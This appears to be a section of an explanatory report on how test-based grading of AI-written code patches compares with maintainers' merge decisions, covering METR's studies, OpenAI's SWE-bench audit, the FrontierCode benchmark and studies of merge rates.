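METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks take people a similar amount of time.

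### Why maintainers refused patches

A refusal shows that the tests were too weak only if the code does something wrong. The maintainers' three main reasons would apply to JSON export as follows:

| Main reason | Example | Were the tests too weak? |
|---|---|---|
| Core function fails | Patch C writes invalid JSON when a cell contains a quotation mark | Yes |
| Other code breaks | A patch damages CSV export, and the benchmark runs no CSV tests | Yes |
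| Poor code quality | A working patch copies code from `to_csv` instead of sharing it | No |

The tests were not meant to measure code quality, so the 42% can't be used as *w*, the share of passing patches that are wrong.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's faults were in code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

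Even when a maintainer rejects a patch for a functional fault, that is one person's judgment, and no new test proves the fault exists. TestJack, which requires such a test, refuted 7.6% of passing patches on the same benchmark, though those patches came from a newer model.

Maintainers considered many of the patches they refused almost ready to merge. If a patch counts as successful when the maintainer rates it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the raw gap falls from 34.9 to 23.8 points. These patches therefore account for about 11 points of the gap.

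The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after a review. This made the models look worse than they would in practice, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of writing mergeable code. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models because missing tests could be a reason to refuse a real pull request.

The maintainers also worked without the automated tests and style checks that projects normally run on a pull request, although METR told them the patches had passed a test-based grader. They may have recognized some gold patches, which were already part of their projects.

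All five models in the study are now old. METR's Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects progress to close even large gaps quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The study also used only one harness and one benchmark, and the gold patches in its sample changed about 17 lines on average, which is smaller than most features.

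### Larger changes

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller comparison in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The developers' own solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines. The three tasks METR describes in detail are all feature requests, so this comparison is closer to feature addition.

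Claude passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge:

| Problem | Among the 4 passing patches | Among the 11 failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests | 4 | 10 |
| Poor documentation | 3 | 89% of those that needed it |
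| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other faults in code quality | 2 | 7 |

One of the four passing patches was a false accept in the sense used here. The reviewers estimated that the passing patches would need an average of 26 minutes of work each before they could be merged, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers spent on each task.

One task was to add a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji made of several parts. Claude's function passed all 26 tests, and METR considered it functionally identical to the developers' version. However, it was longer than theirs, duplicated work that an existing function could do, and lacked adequate tests or documentation.

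Another function had to apply an operation to every element of a list. Claude's version returned the list afterwards, while the developers' version returned nothing. Claude's also skipped empty positions. The task description didn't specify either behavior and no test checked for it, so METR didn't count the differences as faults.

Four passing patches are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. Even if half of all such patches were mergeable, reviewers would refuse all four about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also not maintainers of these projects, and they had no human baseline. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and tests, so some projects might have accepted the same code.

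### How often the tests reject good patches

The 2026 study assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and they found valid patches for only one task (3.7%). By contrast, OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks they audited, mostly tests that were too strict.

These rates measure different things in different samples:

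| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 27 tasks with failing patches, from a pilot and a later check | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts |
| Question for reviewers | Would you merge this patch? | Are the tests and the description fair? |
| Result | A valid patch had failed on 1 of 27 tasks | 82 of 138 tasks had a serious fault |

Neither sample was random. Even if all the tasks that OpenAI left out are sound, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, more than the 5–10% that Brand and Denain of Epoch AI estimated in 2025.

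How many failing patches are correct also depends heavily on the model, since a patch that fails an unfair test may be wrong anyway. Suppose that the 82 faulty tasks reject every correct patch, and that the tests give the right verdict on the other 418. Suppose also that a model is equally likely to write a correct patch for either kind of task:

| Correct patches | Score | Failing patches | Correct patches among them |
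|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 333 | 33 (10%) |
| 70% | 59% | 207 | 57 (28%) |
| 95% | 79% | 103 | 78 (76%) |

The same faulty tests reject correct patches in both cases, but these rejections make up a tenth of the weakest model's failures and three quarters of the strongest model's. OpenAI's finding therefore matters most for strong models, because most of their remaining failures are on the faulty tasks.

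METR's models averaged about 58%, close to the middle row, so on these assumptions its maintainers should have found more than one valid patch. One likely reason they didn't is that faulty tests don't reject every correct patch. Maintainers also refuse working code over its quality, so they wouldn't have counted a wrongly rejected patch as valid if its style was poor. Chance matters too, since even in a random sample, one task in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

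METR's main result holds despite this uncertainty. If maintainers would accept 19% of the patches that failed the tests, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 to about 12 points.

### Merging as a grading standard

Some benchmark builders now aim to measure whether patches are good enough to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites METR's experiments as one reason for doing so. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers write tasks for their own projects and list the criteria for grading patches, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A patch that fails any "blocker", a criterion serious enough to prevent a merge, scores zero. Other patches receive a weighted score based on the criteria they meet.

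Like F2P and P2P tests, the criteria cover new and old behaviour, but they also cover code quality, the model's own tests, and whether the patch makes unnecessary changes. In one task, a C++ program needed a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but a later change to `LOG_WARNING` could send the first line to a different place from the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocker, but the patch would have passed a test that compared only the output.

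FrontierCode also tries to prevent false rejects. For open-ended tasks, a language model can adapt the tests to the names and error messages in a patch, so patch B could pass with `export_json`. However, the language model might also remove a check that the patch should have failed.

The model's own tests must fail on the base commit, which is meant to show that they check something relevant. This is a weak requirement for features, because a test that calls `to_json` and ignores the result would fail on the old code, where the function doesn't exist yet.

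Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. A patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for minor faults, so the share of mergeable patches is at least as high as the score. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Cognition says its reviews often revealed subtle edge cases in the original solutions, so even merged code is not always a reliable standard.

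Merge decisions in everyday work are harder to interpret. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that projects merged 71% of them. This is far above the 40% acceptance rate in METR's study, but about two thirds of the pull requests came from one agent, OpenAI Codex, and developers could revise them before merging. Projects may also reject a pull request for reasons unrelated to its code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that the reasons included workflow and timing problems.

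A merge doesn't prove that the code is correct either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects.

Merge rates may also fail to reflect improvements in the models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied five model upgrades in Claude Code that raised benchmark scores by 5 to 18 points. The share of pull requests merged within seven days fell by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Developers may have given the better models harder work, which would keep the merge rate level even if the code had improved.
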